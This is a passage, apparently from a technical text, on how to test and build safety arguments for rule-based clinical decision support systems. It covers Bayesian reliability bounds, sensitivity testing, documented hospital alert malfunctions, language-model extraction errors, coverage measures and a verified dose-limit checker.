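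Failure-free operation thus supports confidence about a future period about as long as the past one, or shorter. An assessor who wants to trust a system for far longer than it has been tested must have been almost convinced of its reliability before the tests began. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such conviction, including growth models, the quality of the development process, formal proof and independently written versions. They did not think any of these, alone or together, could justify figures like 10^−9.

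### What earlier evidence can add

Their argument allows more modest claims that rest partly on evidence other than testing. An assessor who has a solver's proof that the adviser's rules never give a full dose in kidney failure already knows something about the adviser before testing it. It is hard to turn that evidence into a prior belief without inventing detail, because a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible value of p, and few engineers could defend their choices.

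Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues at City University in London developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor then calculates the least favourable result across all prior distributions that fit those beliefs.

Suppose the proof and a review of the rules make an assessor 90 per cent sure that the adviser has no fault that could cause a hazardous failure, so that p = 0 for such failures. The assessor has no view about the remaining 10 per cent, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that p is at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 10 per cent just above one in 1,000, where p is too high to be acceptable but as hard as possible to detect. After n passes, the probability that p is within the limit is

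0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

This reaches 95 per cent at n = 747, a quarter of the 2,995 tests that the failure-free bound requires.

| Initial confidence that no hazardous fault exists | Passes needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4,329 |
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 70% | 2,097 |
| 90% | 747 |

An assessor who begins with only 20 per cent confidence needs more tests than the ordinary bound requires, so the method does not always reduce the work. It does, however, give a better prediction of future operation. With 90 per cent initial confidence, after any number of passes there is at least a 97 per cent chance that the next period of the same length will be free of hazardous failures, and about a 93 per cent chance for a period ten times as long. Starting from ignorance, the corresponding chances were 50 and 9 per cent. The chances are higher here because the method allows for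 the possibility that the system has no hazardous faults.

That assumption is believable for a minimum competency requirement, which can be simple enough to prove, but not for the overall quality of a medical system's advice, because nobody expects such a system to match the specialists every time. A single hazardous failure also disproves it by showing that p is not zero. The assessor must then discard the 90 per cent probability assigned to p being zero and is left with only the unfavourable remainder.

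The initial figure is also hard to check. An assessor might support it with the record of similar systems, for instance by finding that nine out of ten programs developed and proved in the same way never had a hazardous failure, but few organisations have enough comparable systems. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the 90 per cent already reflects the program's good test results, the assessor cannot use those results to raise it again.

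In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2023) extend the method to dependent tests by letting the assessor include doubts about independence in the calculation. Their example is the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independence can make the result extremely optimistic, because a program with an unacceptable failure rate may still be likely to pass a long series of similar tests.

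Suppose, as a simplification, that the assessor in the earlier example thinks there is an even chance that the tests were so alike that together they amounted to one. However many pass, the 10 per cent probability given to the unfavourable possibility can then lose only about half its weight. The assessor's confidence approaches 0.9 / 0.95, or 94.7 per cent, and never reaches 95 per cent. At that point, it would be better to find more varied cases than to run more of the same kind.

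Proof can also directly reduce the number of tests. The Federal Highway Administration handbook groups inputs together if each condition in the rules has the same truth value for all of them. It recommends one test per group once engineers have proved that the program meets its specification for the whole group. If that test passes, the handbook argues, only an error in the computer or its system software could make another input in the group fail. This is reasonable for a program that only selects from fixed answers. It is less reasonable for one that calculates a dose from the creatinine level, because two inputs in the same group can produce different doses, and a rounding or unit error can affect only one of them. The proof also doesn't rule out mistakes in the specification.

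Engineers can also respond to the limits on testing through the system's design. They usually justify redundant software by multiplying the failure rates of separately written versions, which assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption at such low rates. Burns and Littlewood avoid it in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. They extend an approach by Littlewood and Rushby to a pair of different channels, one of which has a very low failure rate, and their reasoning does not require measuring how far the two depend on each other.

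The idea is to estimate the probability that the second channel contains any fault at all, instead of how often it fails. Suppose a load planner produces a dangerous plan once in 10,000 uses, and engineers put the chance that its simple centre-of-gravity checker has any fault at one in 100. A dangerous plan can get through only if the planner fails and the checker is faulty. If the planner's failures are independent of whether the checker has a fault, the probability of this is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. About 30,000 passed tests could support the first figure. The second has to come from proof and review, which are practical for a checker of a few dozen lines but much harder for the planner's rule base. Both figures are uncertain, and if the same optimism influenced both, their product will be too low.

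## Inputs near the tests, changed rules and failures in use

A passed test shows that one version of the rules handled one input correctly. Random sampling lets a tester estimate how often the system fails, but a physician with a patient whose case wasn't tested needs to know whether the result of the nearest test still holds. It holds only if the system treats similar inputs alike and is right to do so. Engineers routinely rely on such continuity, for example when they assume that a bridge that carries a 40-tonne lorry will carry a 39-tonne one, but a rule-based system doesn't guarantee it.

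### How similar inputs get different answers

The simplest cause is a threshold, such as the dosing adviser's creatinine limit of 150. Another is conflict resolution, which made the adviser's answer depend on the order in which facts were entered. A tester can find both problems fairly easily by reading thresholds off the rules and entering the facts in a different order. Problems caused by certainty factors are harder to find, because the point at which the answer changes may not appear in any rule.

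In the earlier calculation, rules 1 and 2 contributed 0.56 in favour of reducing the dose, and rule 3 contributed −0.5 times c, the certainty that the infection is severe. The combined certainty is therefore (0.56 − 0.5c) / (1 − 0.5c). Suppose another rule orders a repeat blood test if this certainty is above 0.2.

| Certainty that the infection is severe | Combined certainty of a reduction | Repeat blood test |
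|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.12 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.85 | 0.23 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | Yes |

The answer changes at 0.9, a number that appears in no rule. A tester who tried only 1.0 and 0.95 would think the system was stable. At exactly 0.9, the answer could depend on how the computer rounds. A small change to a rule can also change the answer. Raising rule 2's factor from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the figure in the first row from 0.12 to 0.28, so the program orders the blood test.

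### Perturbing inputs, certainties and rule order

Rushby recommended sensitivity analysis, in which testers systematically alter the cases they already have and look for large changes in the output. It is a cheap way to learn more from the few cases that experts have judged. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Take a case with an approved answer, and record the answer and the rules that fired.
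2. Change one input at a time. Move each number by its usual measurement error, then to the values on either side of the nearest threshold. Reverse each yes/no answer, then leave it blank.
3. Change each certainty that the user enters by 0.1 and then 0.2. Do the same, separately, for the factors in the rules.
4. Enter the same facts in other orders, and repeat the case under every conflict resolution strategy the engine offers.
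5. Whenever the output changes, compare the rules that fired and look for a requirement that justifies the difference.

With 50 yes/no inputs, each case has 50 neighbours that differ in one answer and 1,225 that differ in two, so a computer can try them all in moments. For the fourth step, Rushby wanted inference engines to have a testing mode that explores every successful path instead of stopping at the first. Such a mode could have exposed the fault that rule order concealed in the manoeuvring unit. The shells of 1988 lacked one, so he suggested switching between strategies as a weaker substitute. If the answers differ, someone has to check whether they are all acceptable.

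A large change in output is sometimes correct. Rushby warned that sensitivity analysis favours continuity, and that this is dangerous where superficially similar symptoms call for very different diagnoses, though even then he expected some further evidence to support the difference. The jump between 150 and 151 is correct if the guideline sets its limit there. Recording a penicillin allergy should change the prescription completely, so an unchanged output would be a failure. The order of entry should never affect the dose, and a drop in certainty from 0.9 to 0.85 should rarely matter, because no nurse can judge certainty that finely. Testers should therefore write down the expected effect of each change before running it.

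Getting stable answers for similar patients is only limited evidence that the answers are right. If the adviser has no rule about a drug interaction, it will give the same wrong dose to a test patient who takes both drugs and to every similar patient. Testers also can't use these similar cases to estimate a failure rate, because they are not a random sample.

### Inputs outside the system's knowledge

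An expert system can perform well on the cases its rules cover and fail abruptly just outside them, a weakness called brittleness. If the dosing adviser has rules only for adults and a nurse enters the details of a six-year-old, it recommends an adult dose, because no rule mentions age. The error does not lower its certainty factors, because they measure the evidence for a conclusion and not whether the rules apply to the patient.

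The usual remedy is a check that runs before the rules and declines any case outside a stated range of ages, drugs, units and plausible values. Developers can also make the program decline whenever no rule applies, instead of treating the lack of a warning as approval. Missing facts require a different check, which determines whether they could change the program's answer.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, built such a check for six medical scores. One of them, HEART, rates patients with chest pain as low risk at 0 to 3 points and moderate risk at 4 to 6. A troponin blood test contributes up to 2 points. If the other items add up to 2 and the troponin result is missing, the total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the program prompts for the result. If the other items add up to 0, the total cannot exceed 2, so the program reports low risk without it.

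In 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, this method put 0.1 per cent of patients in too low a risk category. When the same program treated missing facts as normal, it put 8.5 per cent too low. Vera Zúñiga designed the test so that the notes in half the cases did not settle the category, so 8.5 per cent is not an estimate of the error rate in a real hospital. But gaps are common in real notes too. Only 52 per cent of 584 published case reports contained enough information to settle the category, and for HEART the figure was 13 per cent.

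A program that declines to answer can avoid errors, but it also leaves cases unclassified. When the simulated clinician could not answer one question in ten and got some others wrong, the share of cases that the program classified correctly fell from 99.4 to 87.0 per cent, mostly because the program declined to answer. Systems that decline when their confidence is low face the same trade-off. In the results reported in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a system called Decision2Care was wrong in 71 of about 546 cases.

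| Rule for answering | Cases answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | About 546 | 71 |
| Confidence of at least 0.70 | 269 | 4 |
| Confidence of at least 0.80 | 148 | 1 |
| Strictest cut-off, chosen to leave no errors | 69 | 0 |

To eliminate every error, the system would have had to decline seven cases in eight. Even 69 correct answers out of 69 would be consistent with a failure rate of about 4 per cent, and this set looks better than it should because the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the errors. For a safety argument, the tester should add cases from outside the system's scope and report how many of them it answers, which measures the danger. The tester should also report how many ordinary cases the system declines, because clinicians may stop using a program that declines too often or learn to get around its checks.

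### After someone edits a rule

The main difficulty in regression testing is knowing what else an edit affects. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold in the adviser's rule 1 from 150 to 130. The rule concludes that kidney function is poor. If 12 other rules use that conclusion to set doses, choose drugs or order scans, changing this one number affects all of them.

Rerunning only the tests that fired rule 1 before the edit would miss the patients whose results now change, those with a creatinine from 131 to 150, because rule 1 did not fire for them under the old threshold. A safer method is to follow the dependency graph forward from the edited rule and rerun every test that could reach an affected conclusion under either version. This can still miss changed results, because a new rule can change the agenda order of rules that share no facts with it.

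If the engine is fast, it is simpler to rerun every stored test. Of 3,000 tests, perhaps 40 will give a new answer, and experts need to judge only those. The tester should also look for answers that ought to have changed but did not, because the stored answers reflect the old guideline. TEIRESIAS, an early tool that Rushby describes, checked the new rules themselves against patterns in MYCIN's existing ones. It would flag a rule that left out the patient's age, for example, when similar rules included it.

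Old results remain valid for inputs that the edit provably cannot affect. Suppose the adviser passed 3,688 random tests before the edit, which bound its failure rate below 0.1 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence. Suppose also that the edit can affect only patients with a creatinine from 131 to 150, who make up 4 per cent of consultations. If 146 new random tests on such patients all pass, the failure rate for these patients is below 2.5 per cent with the same confidence. The overall rate is then below 0.1 + 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the same limit with new tests alone would take 1,497 passes.

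Without such an analysis, testers have to restart the count. Old test results can also stop applying even when the rules haven't changed, because the rules depend on drug codes, laboratory formats and other software that people change for other reasons.

### Four malfunctions at one hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It estimates the number of missed or unwanted alerts by comparing the actual count with a model of the normal rate, which allows for growth over time and fewer alerts at weekends.

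| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 | Over 3 years | 9,774 missed alerts | An alert failed to appear in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 missed alerts | Researchers reviewed graphs of alert counts |
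| All reminders | A software upgrade included a tidying of the code | A few days | 859,182 unwanted alerts | Users complained at once |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 unwanted alerts | Users complained almost at once |

The two faults that silenced alerts lasted for years, while the two that produced unwanted alerts lasted for days or weeks. Any physician would notice that the program was recommending mammograms for a two-month-old boy, as it did after the upgrade, but nobody notices an alert that does not appear. For the lead test, somebody removed the faulty conditions in 2011, again without recording the change, and the researchers discovered the failure only after it was over.

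Testing before release could not have caught any of the four faults, because the alerts had worked correctly at first. Rerunning old tests could have caught the lead fault, but the hospital had no process for testing rules that nobody meant to change. Even rerunning tests could have missed the amiodarone fault, because patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code in their records and the alert still worked for them. A test that used a patient created before November 2009 would have kept passing. To detect the fault, a tester had to enter a new prescription for the drug in the live ordering system.

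Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of hospital software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction, and 11 saw four or more a year. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey shows that malfunctions also happened outside Boston, but it doesn't measure how common they were.

### Which faults testing could have caught

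*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017), a much larger study, classified 68 cases from 14 US sites. The rule was faulty from the day it went live in 37 cases and worked at first in the other 31. The last column below is an inference from the descriptions of each cause.

| Cause | Cases | Could a test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst built the rule incorrectly | 14 | Yes, before release |
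| Designers left something out or misunderstood it | 11 | Before release, if independent experts supplied the answers |
| New drug or laboratory code | 10 | Only after the code changed |
| Defect in the records software | 10 | Usually only after an upgrade |
| Error in moving rules between computer systems | 7 | Yes, in the live system |
| New kind of value or unit | 6 | Partly, by entering unexpected values |
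| Failure of an outside service | 4 | Partly, by switching the service off |
| Message did not match the rule | 3 | Yes, before release |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | Only by checking the live system |
| Shared component changed for another rule | 1 | Yes, by rerunning old tests |

Some of the unexpected values were predictable. One rule needed a number for potassium and malfunctioned when the laboratory reported "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that the sample was spoiled. The shared component was a list of codes for coronary artery disease. An analyst corrected it to repair one alert, unaware that another alert also used it.

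Users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and testing discovered only five. These figures understate how many faults testing finds, because the collection generally excluded those that testers had caught before release. It also depended largely on what people remembered or chose to report, so it probably contains too few silent failures. Even so, 18 of the cases involved alerts that failed to appear.

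Later cases show that a small change can make a working rule fail. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe an alert that suggested treatment to smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. One of these drugs, varenicline, was then sold only as a tablet. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software automatically added it to the list of anti-smoking drugs. Smokers who used the spray then stopped receiving the alert. One of the researchers found the fault after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook. The team advises developers to specify how patients take a drug even if it currently comes in only one form.

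Conditions in a hospital can change while its software stays the same. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a Mayo Clinic alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, but technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent edit. The clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. Earlier results for the alert no longer applied to the conditions in which it ran, as happens when a test profile no longer matches real use.

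### Monitoring the system in use

A hospital can detect some of these failures by counting how often each rule fires. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. A specialist reviewed a graph of each alert and picked out 21 with odd patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had harmless causes, and the team could not explain the other nine. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One involved a flu vaccination reminder that staff switched off every spring and, in two years, forgot to switch back on.

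Kassakian and colleagues also tried automatic control charts, which flag a count that is too far from its average. For counts of independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. If an alert fires an average of 80 times a month, the standard deviation is about 9, so a chart with limits three standard deviations from the average flags counts below 53 or above 107. A fall to fewer than ten, which happened to an alert about a blood thinner, would be flagged in the first month.

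The method is weakest for rare alerts, which may be the most important. An alert that fires four times a month has a standard deviation of 2, so the lower limit is below zero and even a month with no firings does not cross it. The researchers' charts also flagged eight counts in a row on the same side of the average, but this takes eight months with monthly counts. Only 154 of the 226 alerts had a history stable enough for the method. Among these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 odd patterns the specialist had seen, and 44 alerts that had looked normal to the specialist.

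For a rare but critical rule, a hospital could instead enter a new prescription for a fictional patient in the live system every night and check that the alert appears. It can also read what clinicians write when they override an alert. One comment, "cyclosporine is eye drops!", led a hospital to correct an alert meant only for patients who took the drug by mouth or injection. Circle Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) summarises 47 measures that experts agreed on, but notes that not every organisation has the staff and money for all of them.

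### When a language model writes the rules

Developers now use language models to turn guidelines into rules. The model may leave out part of a guideline, and tests based only on the finished rules will not reveal the omission, so the tests must also cover the source text. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 translated British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into 40 and 56 rules, respectively. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text, judged most of them correct and rarely found invented content. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent" in a recommendation for a scan.

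The team then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 fictional patients. The system's F1 score was 82.5 per cent. This score combines the share of its recommendations that were correct with the share of all correct recommendations that it made. The model that wrote the rules had also translated the patient descriptions into facts, so the score reflects mistakes in both tasks. Twenty patients are also too few to test every rule and exception.

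Testers therefore need to measure coverage of the source text as well as the rules. A person should write a test from the guideline for every recommendation and every qualification, such as "urgent" or "aged 60 and over". *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that makes this easier. The model must cite the legal passage behind each rule, and a program looks up that passage. Testers could use the citations to list passages that no rule cites, but a citation does not show that the rule captures the whole passage. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) says that ambiguous text can lead to incomplete or wrong rules, so whoever wrote the policy will need to decide how to resolve some errors.

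Tests can also check the effect of the rules directly. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) had models write rules for a health insurance policy, then ran test claims through them to check whether each decision was correct. The models' rules relied on existing helper rules, so a mistake in a helper could affect many decisions, as could a mistake in a shared conclusion in the dosing adviser.

### When a language model reads the notes

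In other systems, a language model reads free text and supplies the facts, and fixed rules make the decision. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for dividing the work this way. On one set of guideline cases, with a small model, Qwen3-8B, supplying the facts, the rules reached the correct conclusion 96.3 per cent of the time. The best method that left the decision to the same model scored 83.7 per cent. On another set the two approaches were almost equal, because the rules often left several options open.

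But the rules pass on any mistake in their inputs. For lung cancer cases written in English, 70.6 per cent of the drugs the system recommended were right when the researchers supplied the correct cancer stage. The figure fell to 65.2 per cent when the system had to work out the stage from the record, and the system got the exact stage right in only about 32 per cent of cases. These rates come from a small model, and the best current models would probably do better.

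Small error rates also add up. If a decision depends on 12 facts and the model misreads each one 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 11 per cent of patients will have at least one wrong fact. Not every wrong fact changes the decision, but testing the rules on correct inputs cannot show how many do.

The kind of error matters as much as the rate. In Vera Zúñiga's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 recorded a finding as absent when the note did not mention it about once in 45 cases. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, missed 17 per cent of the findings that notes explicitly ruled out, but it marked them as unknown, so the program asked about them and lost almost no accuracy. Recording an unmentioned finding as absent is much rarer but more dangerous, because the rules then treat the finding as settled.

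Confidence scores do not reliably catch such mistakes. Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, had two models extract 25 items from each of 1,113 reports. Across all items, the models' stated probabilities differed from their actual accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. But the probabilities did not flag items that a model systematically got wrong, and the models did poorly on items that the report did not mention. A system that withheld only low-confidence answers would therefore still pass some of these errors to the rules.

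A system's answer can now also depend on how a question is worded. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 1,664 questions about patients' records. A cancer specialist reviewed the answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and found clinically significant errors in 48, or about 3 per cent of all the answers. The true figure could be higher, because the specialist did not review the answers that the grader had passed. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, the model answered one version correctly and the other incorrectly in 35 pairs.

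The tester can no longer list every possible input, and covering all three-way combinations of the structured facts tests only the rules, not the step that extracts those facts from the notes. To test that step, the tester needs notes that state each fact, notes that deny it and notes that leave it out. Vera Zúñiga's notes also included values in other units, results from earlier visits and illnesses implied only by a prescription. The tester can then reword the notes, reorder their sentences and add typing errors, and check that the extracted facts stay the same. Some tests also have to run from the original note to the final decision, because only these show which reading errors the rules turn into dangerous advice.

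A hosted language model, like a drug code, can change without any action by the hospital. Tests of the rules on structured inputs remain valid after such an update, but the tester has to repeat the tests of the reading step and those that run from note to decision.

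## Building the safety argument around the test evidence

By this stage the developers of the dosing adviser could have a solver's proof of one property, several coverage figures and a random sample of passed tests. A hospital deciding whether to use the program needs to know what these results together establish about its safety. To show this, the developers list the hazards, state a claim about each one and attach evidence to each claim. They then look for defeaters, which are facts that would stop the evidence from supporting the claim. A defeater may contradict the claim, as a recorded overdose would, or show that the evidence, though true, is irrelevant, as when a claim about children rests on tests with adults.

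### From hazards to claims

Suppose the adviser recommends doses of 12 kidney-cleared drugs for adults on general wards. It could harm a patient by recommending too much of a drug, recommending too little to control an infection, giving no warning when the physician takes silence as approval, or displaying one patient's dose in another's record. Each hazard needs its own claim, because a program that recommended only very small doses would never cause an overdose but would leave infections untreated.

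The rest of this example covers only the overdose. The developers claim that when physicians use version 4.2 for the listed drugs on adult wards, it displays a hazardous overdose in at most one consultation in 10,000. They define a hazardous overdose as a daily dose above the highest safe one for the patient's actual kidney function, age and weight. The definition uses actual values because a dose that suits the recorded creatinine can still be an overdose if the record is wrong.

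The developers run 2,995 consultations sampled from the operational profile and see no hazardous overdose. The bound derived earlier then puts the rate at no more than one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, which is ten times the target. In a hospital with 200 consultations a day, one in 1,000 means an overdose every five days, while the target allows one every 50 days. Even this weaker claim holds only if the developers can answer several objections.

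| Objection to the test result | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The sample came from daytime consultations on two wards | Logs showing how use differs on other wards and at night |
| The pharmacists who judged the doses may have missed an overdose | Their miss rate on planted overdoses |
| The same patients appear many times | A count of separate patients |
| Someone edited a rule after test 1,800 | Records showing that version 4.2 ran every test |
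| The pharmacists judged doses against recorded values, which may be wrong | A separate audit of the records |

Some answers to these objections change the bound. For example, if the pharmacists catch 90 per cent of planted overdoses, it rises to about one in 900. The last objection is more serious, because tests judged against recorded values give no information about overdoses caused by wrong records.

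### What each kind of coverage contributes

Coverage cannot close the tenfold gap, because it does not measure a failure rate. It can answer objections such as "the tests never used the rules for frail patients". Each figure describes the tests, so applying it to patients outside them requires a further premise. The table assumes that every test passed and that the oracle was right.

| What the tests cover fully | Claim this supports | Extra premise for untested cases |
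|---|---|---|
| All inputs that affect an output | The output is right for every listed combination | Nothing else affects it, such as the order of entry |
| t-way combinations | No combination of t values caused a visible failure | Every failure depends on at most t inputs, and no other input hid one |
| Input classes | The system handles at least one member of each class | It treats all members alike, and every patient belongs to a class |
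| Rules | Each rule has fired in a case with the right answer | A faulty rule would have shown itself in that case, and no rule is missing |
| Paths | Each chain of rules has led to a right conclusion | Paths do not interfere with one another, and the list of paths is complete |
| Mutants | The tests detect every planted change | The developers' real mistakes resemble the planted ones |
| Guideline passages | The system follows each recommendation in at least one case | The guideline is right and covers the patients who will appear |
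| Situations | The system has coped with each listed kind of circumstance | It behaves alike in all circumstances of that kind |

Several high coverage scores do not make a stronger safety argument than one if they all depend on the same assumption. Full rule coverage and full path coverage both depend on no rule being missing, so one forgotten drug interaction invalidates both as evidence of safety. Guideline coverage does not depend on that assumption, so it would add more to the argument than another measure based on the rules.

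### Situation coverage

In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed, for autonomous robots, the measure in the table's last row. They imagine a courier robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather but has no plan for snow. Tests that cover everything the software distinguishes would leave out snow, just as tests that cover every rule do not cover a missing one. The tester therefore describes the outside world separately from the program, divides it into kinds of situation and counts how many the tests reach.

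The paper's worked example is a driverless car in a simulator. It simplifies junctions to roads that meet from four compass directions. Any selection of at least one direction makes a junction shape, which gives 2^4 − 1 = 15 shapes. The example also includes four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians. Requiring the car to meet each shape and each kind of road user at least once gives 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover, while requiring it to meet every kind of road user at every shape gives 15 × 4 = 60. The simulator marks a case as covered only when the car interacts with that road user at that junction, because putting both on the map does not ensure that they meet.

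A hospital could do the same for the dosing adviser. It might list five circumstances (a late laboratory result, dialysis begun since the last result, a transfer between wards, an estimated weight, a failed laboratory link) and three kinds of user (nurse, physician, pharmacist), making 15 boxes, none of which has to correspond to a rule.

It is hard to say how much confidence a full set of ticks justifies. Alexander and colleagues describe a car that turns at the same moment as a lorry without allowing for the lorry's length. The failure appears only if the two vehicles arrive from certain directions at certain speeds. The 60 boxes do not specify these, so a tester could tick every box and still miss the failure. Whoever chooses the boxes assumes that the system either fails everywhere in a box or nowhere in it. This is the same assumption that underlies revealing subdomains, applied to the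 world outside the program.

The researchers who proposed situation coverage argue that the measure cannot be convincing without a theory that justifies its divisions. Such a theory could come from past trouble with similar systems, an abstract model of the system, or a systematic breakdown of its environment. Planted faults can expose a poor set of divisions but cannot show that a set is good enough for safety-critical use. The researchers also consider it unclear how much assurance a score below 100 per cent provides. Situation coverage is therefore better at finding defeaters than at supporting a numerical claim, and they recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

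### Adding a dose-limit checker

The developers could close the tenfold gap with 29,956 passed tests, but at five minutes a case, the pharmacists would need about 2,500 hours to judge them. Instead, the developers add a checker, a separate program that receives the drug, the proposed daily dose and the patient's creatinine, age and weight. It assigns the patient to one of four bands of kidney function and looks up the highest permitted dose in a table of 48 limits (12 drugs by four bands). If the proposed dose is higher, the checker blocks it and refers the case to a pharmacist. Engineers use a solver to verify that the checker blocks every dose above the tabulated limit for all inputs, including blanks and implausible values.

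The proof establishes that any dose reaching the screen through the checker is within the limit for the values supplied. A hazardous overdose can therefore reach the screen only if it bypassed the checker, the limit was too high, the units did not match or the patient's data were wrong.

| Premise that now carries the claim | How it could be false | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The 48 limits are correct | A copying slip, a revised drug label, or a second drug that lowers the safe dose | Two pharmacists enter the limits separately from current labels and repeat this after each revision |
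| The units agree | A ward records weight in pounds and the checker reads kilograms | Tests of every live link, and rejection of values without a unit |
| The patient's data are correct | An old creatinine result, an estimated weight, or another patient's result | An audit of records against repeat measurements |
| Nothing bypasses the checker | Printed summaries, a backup system, or an old copy of the checker | Inspection of every route to the user, and a nightly test overdose in the live system |

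Range checks catch only some of these errors. If a weight of 150 pounds (68 kilograms) is entered as 150 kilograms, the value is still plausible, but any limit based on weight more than doubles. A wrong entry in the table would fail for every patient in that band who receives that drug, whenever the adviser proposes a dose between the true limit and the wrong one.

The premise that the patient's data are correct is the hardest to support. Suppose the developers audit 6,000 consultations and find none in which a wrong record led to a hazardous dose. That puts an upper bound of one in 2,000 on the rate of such failures, which is five times the entire target of one in 10,000. To lower the bound to the target, they need 29,956 audited consultations without a failure, the same number of cases that the checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

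The audit takes less work than the tests, because a computer can compare each recorded value with the next measurement and pharmacists only need to check the discrepancies. At 200 consultations a day, it would take five months. It has weaknesses too, because a real change in kidney function can look like an error, and the audit will miss a mistake that is made the same way twice.

A clean audit of 29,956 cases would use up the entire allowance of one in 10,000. The developers would then have to treat the other three premises as certain. If they reserved half the allowance for those premises, they would need a clean audit of 59,914 cases.

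With 95 per cent confidence, the system displays a hazardous overdose in at most one consultation in 10,000, provided that the limits are right, the units agree and nothing bypasses the checker. The hospital has to see these conditions next to the number because its staff will have to maintain them. The claim no longer depends on the 2,995 tests, but they still show that the checker should rarely have to act and that a short bypass would put few patients at risk.

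### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Developers who cannot verify a checker may try to test it instead. If it misses one in 100 randomly chosen overdoses and the adviser proposes an overdose in one consultation in 1,000, it is tempting to multiply the two and claim one in 100,000. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(adviser fails) × P(checker fails, given that the adviser has failed).

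The last term is the checker's miss rate on overdoses the adviser proposes, which can be far higher than its miss rate on random ones. Suppose the adviser proposes 1,000 overdoses in a million consultations, 400 of them because the recorded creatinine is too low. The checker uses the same record and passes all 400. Even if it blocks the other 600, the combined rate is one in 2,500, which is 40 times the rate obtained by multiplication and four times the target.

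Having different people write two programs does not establish that the programs fail independently. Alexander and colleagues warn that testers may share the programmers' misunderstandings. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Without evidence of how the failures are related, the combined failure rate can be as high as the smaller of the two rates, which is one in 1,000 here. The safety argument therefore could not claim a lower failure rate by including the checker.

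To reach the target, the developers must show that the checker misses at most one in ten of the adviser's own overdoses. Blocking all of 29 such overdoses would support this at 95 per cent confidence. But the adviser produced no overdoses in 2,995 tests, so there are none to test the checker on. The developers could damage some of the adviser's rules and use the resulting overdoses, if they can argue that real faults would produce similar ones. To be 95 per cent confident in both figures together, they would need 3,688 passed consultations and 36 blocked overdoses. They can also reduce the dependence by design, for example by having the checker read creatinine directly from the laboratory while the adviser uses the nurse's entry.

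Rule-based systems have also been used to check commands for safety. *The Safety-Bag Expert System in the Electronic Railway Interlocking System Elektra* (Klein, 1991) describes an Austrian signalling system in which one channel computes commands for signals and points. A second channel, with its own specification written as rules, checks whether each command is safe.

### Safety reasoning inside the expert system

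A table of limits protects only against dangers that someone has expressed as a number. In *Safe and Sound*, Fox and Das (2000) proposed giving medical expert systems explicit knowledge about safety to reason with during use. They doubted that careful design and testing before release could anticipate every hazard in a patient's treatment. The program assembles arguments for and against each option, and general safety rules determine which plans it may adopt.

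These general rules draw on a study of cancer treatment protocols. They require the program to anticipate and prevent side effects, to monitor for them, and to avoid any action that would make an existing hazard worse. For example, the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin can both damage the kidneys, so the program should avoid giving gentamicin to a patient on cisplatin. Because the rule refers to side effects instead of named drugs, it can also apply to a pair that nobody has tested. Fox and Das express such obligations and permissions in a formal logic, so people can inspect and analyze them.

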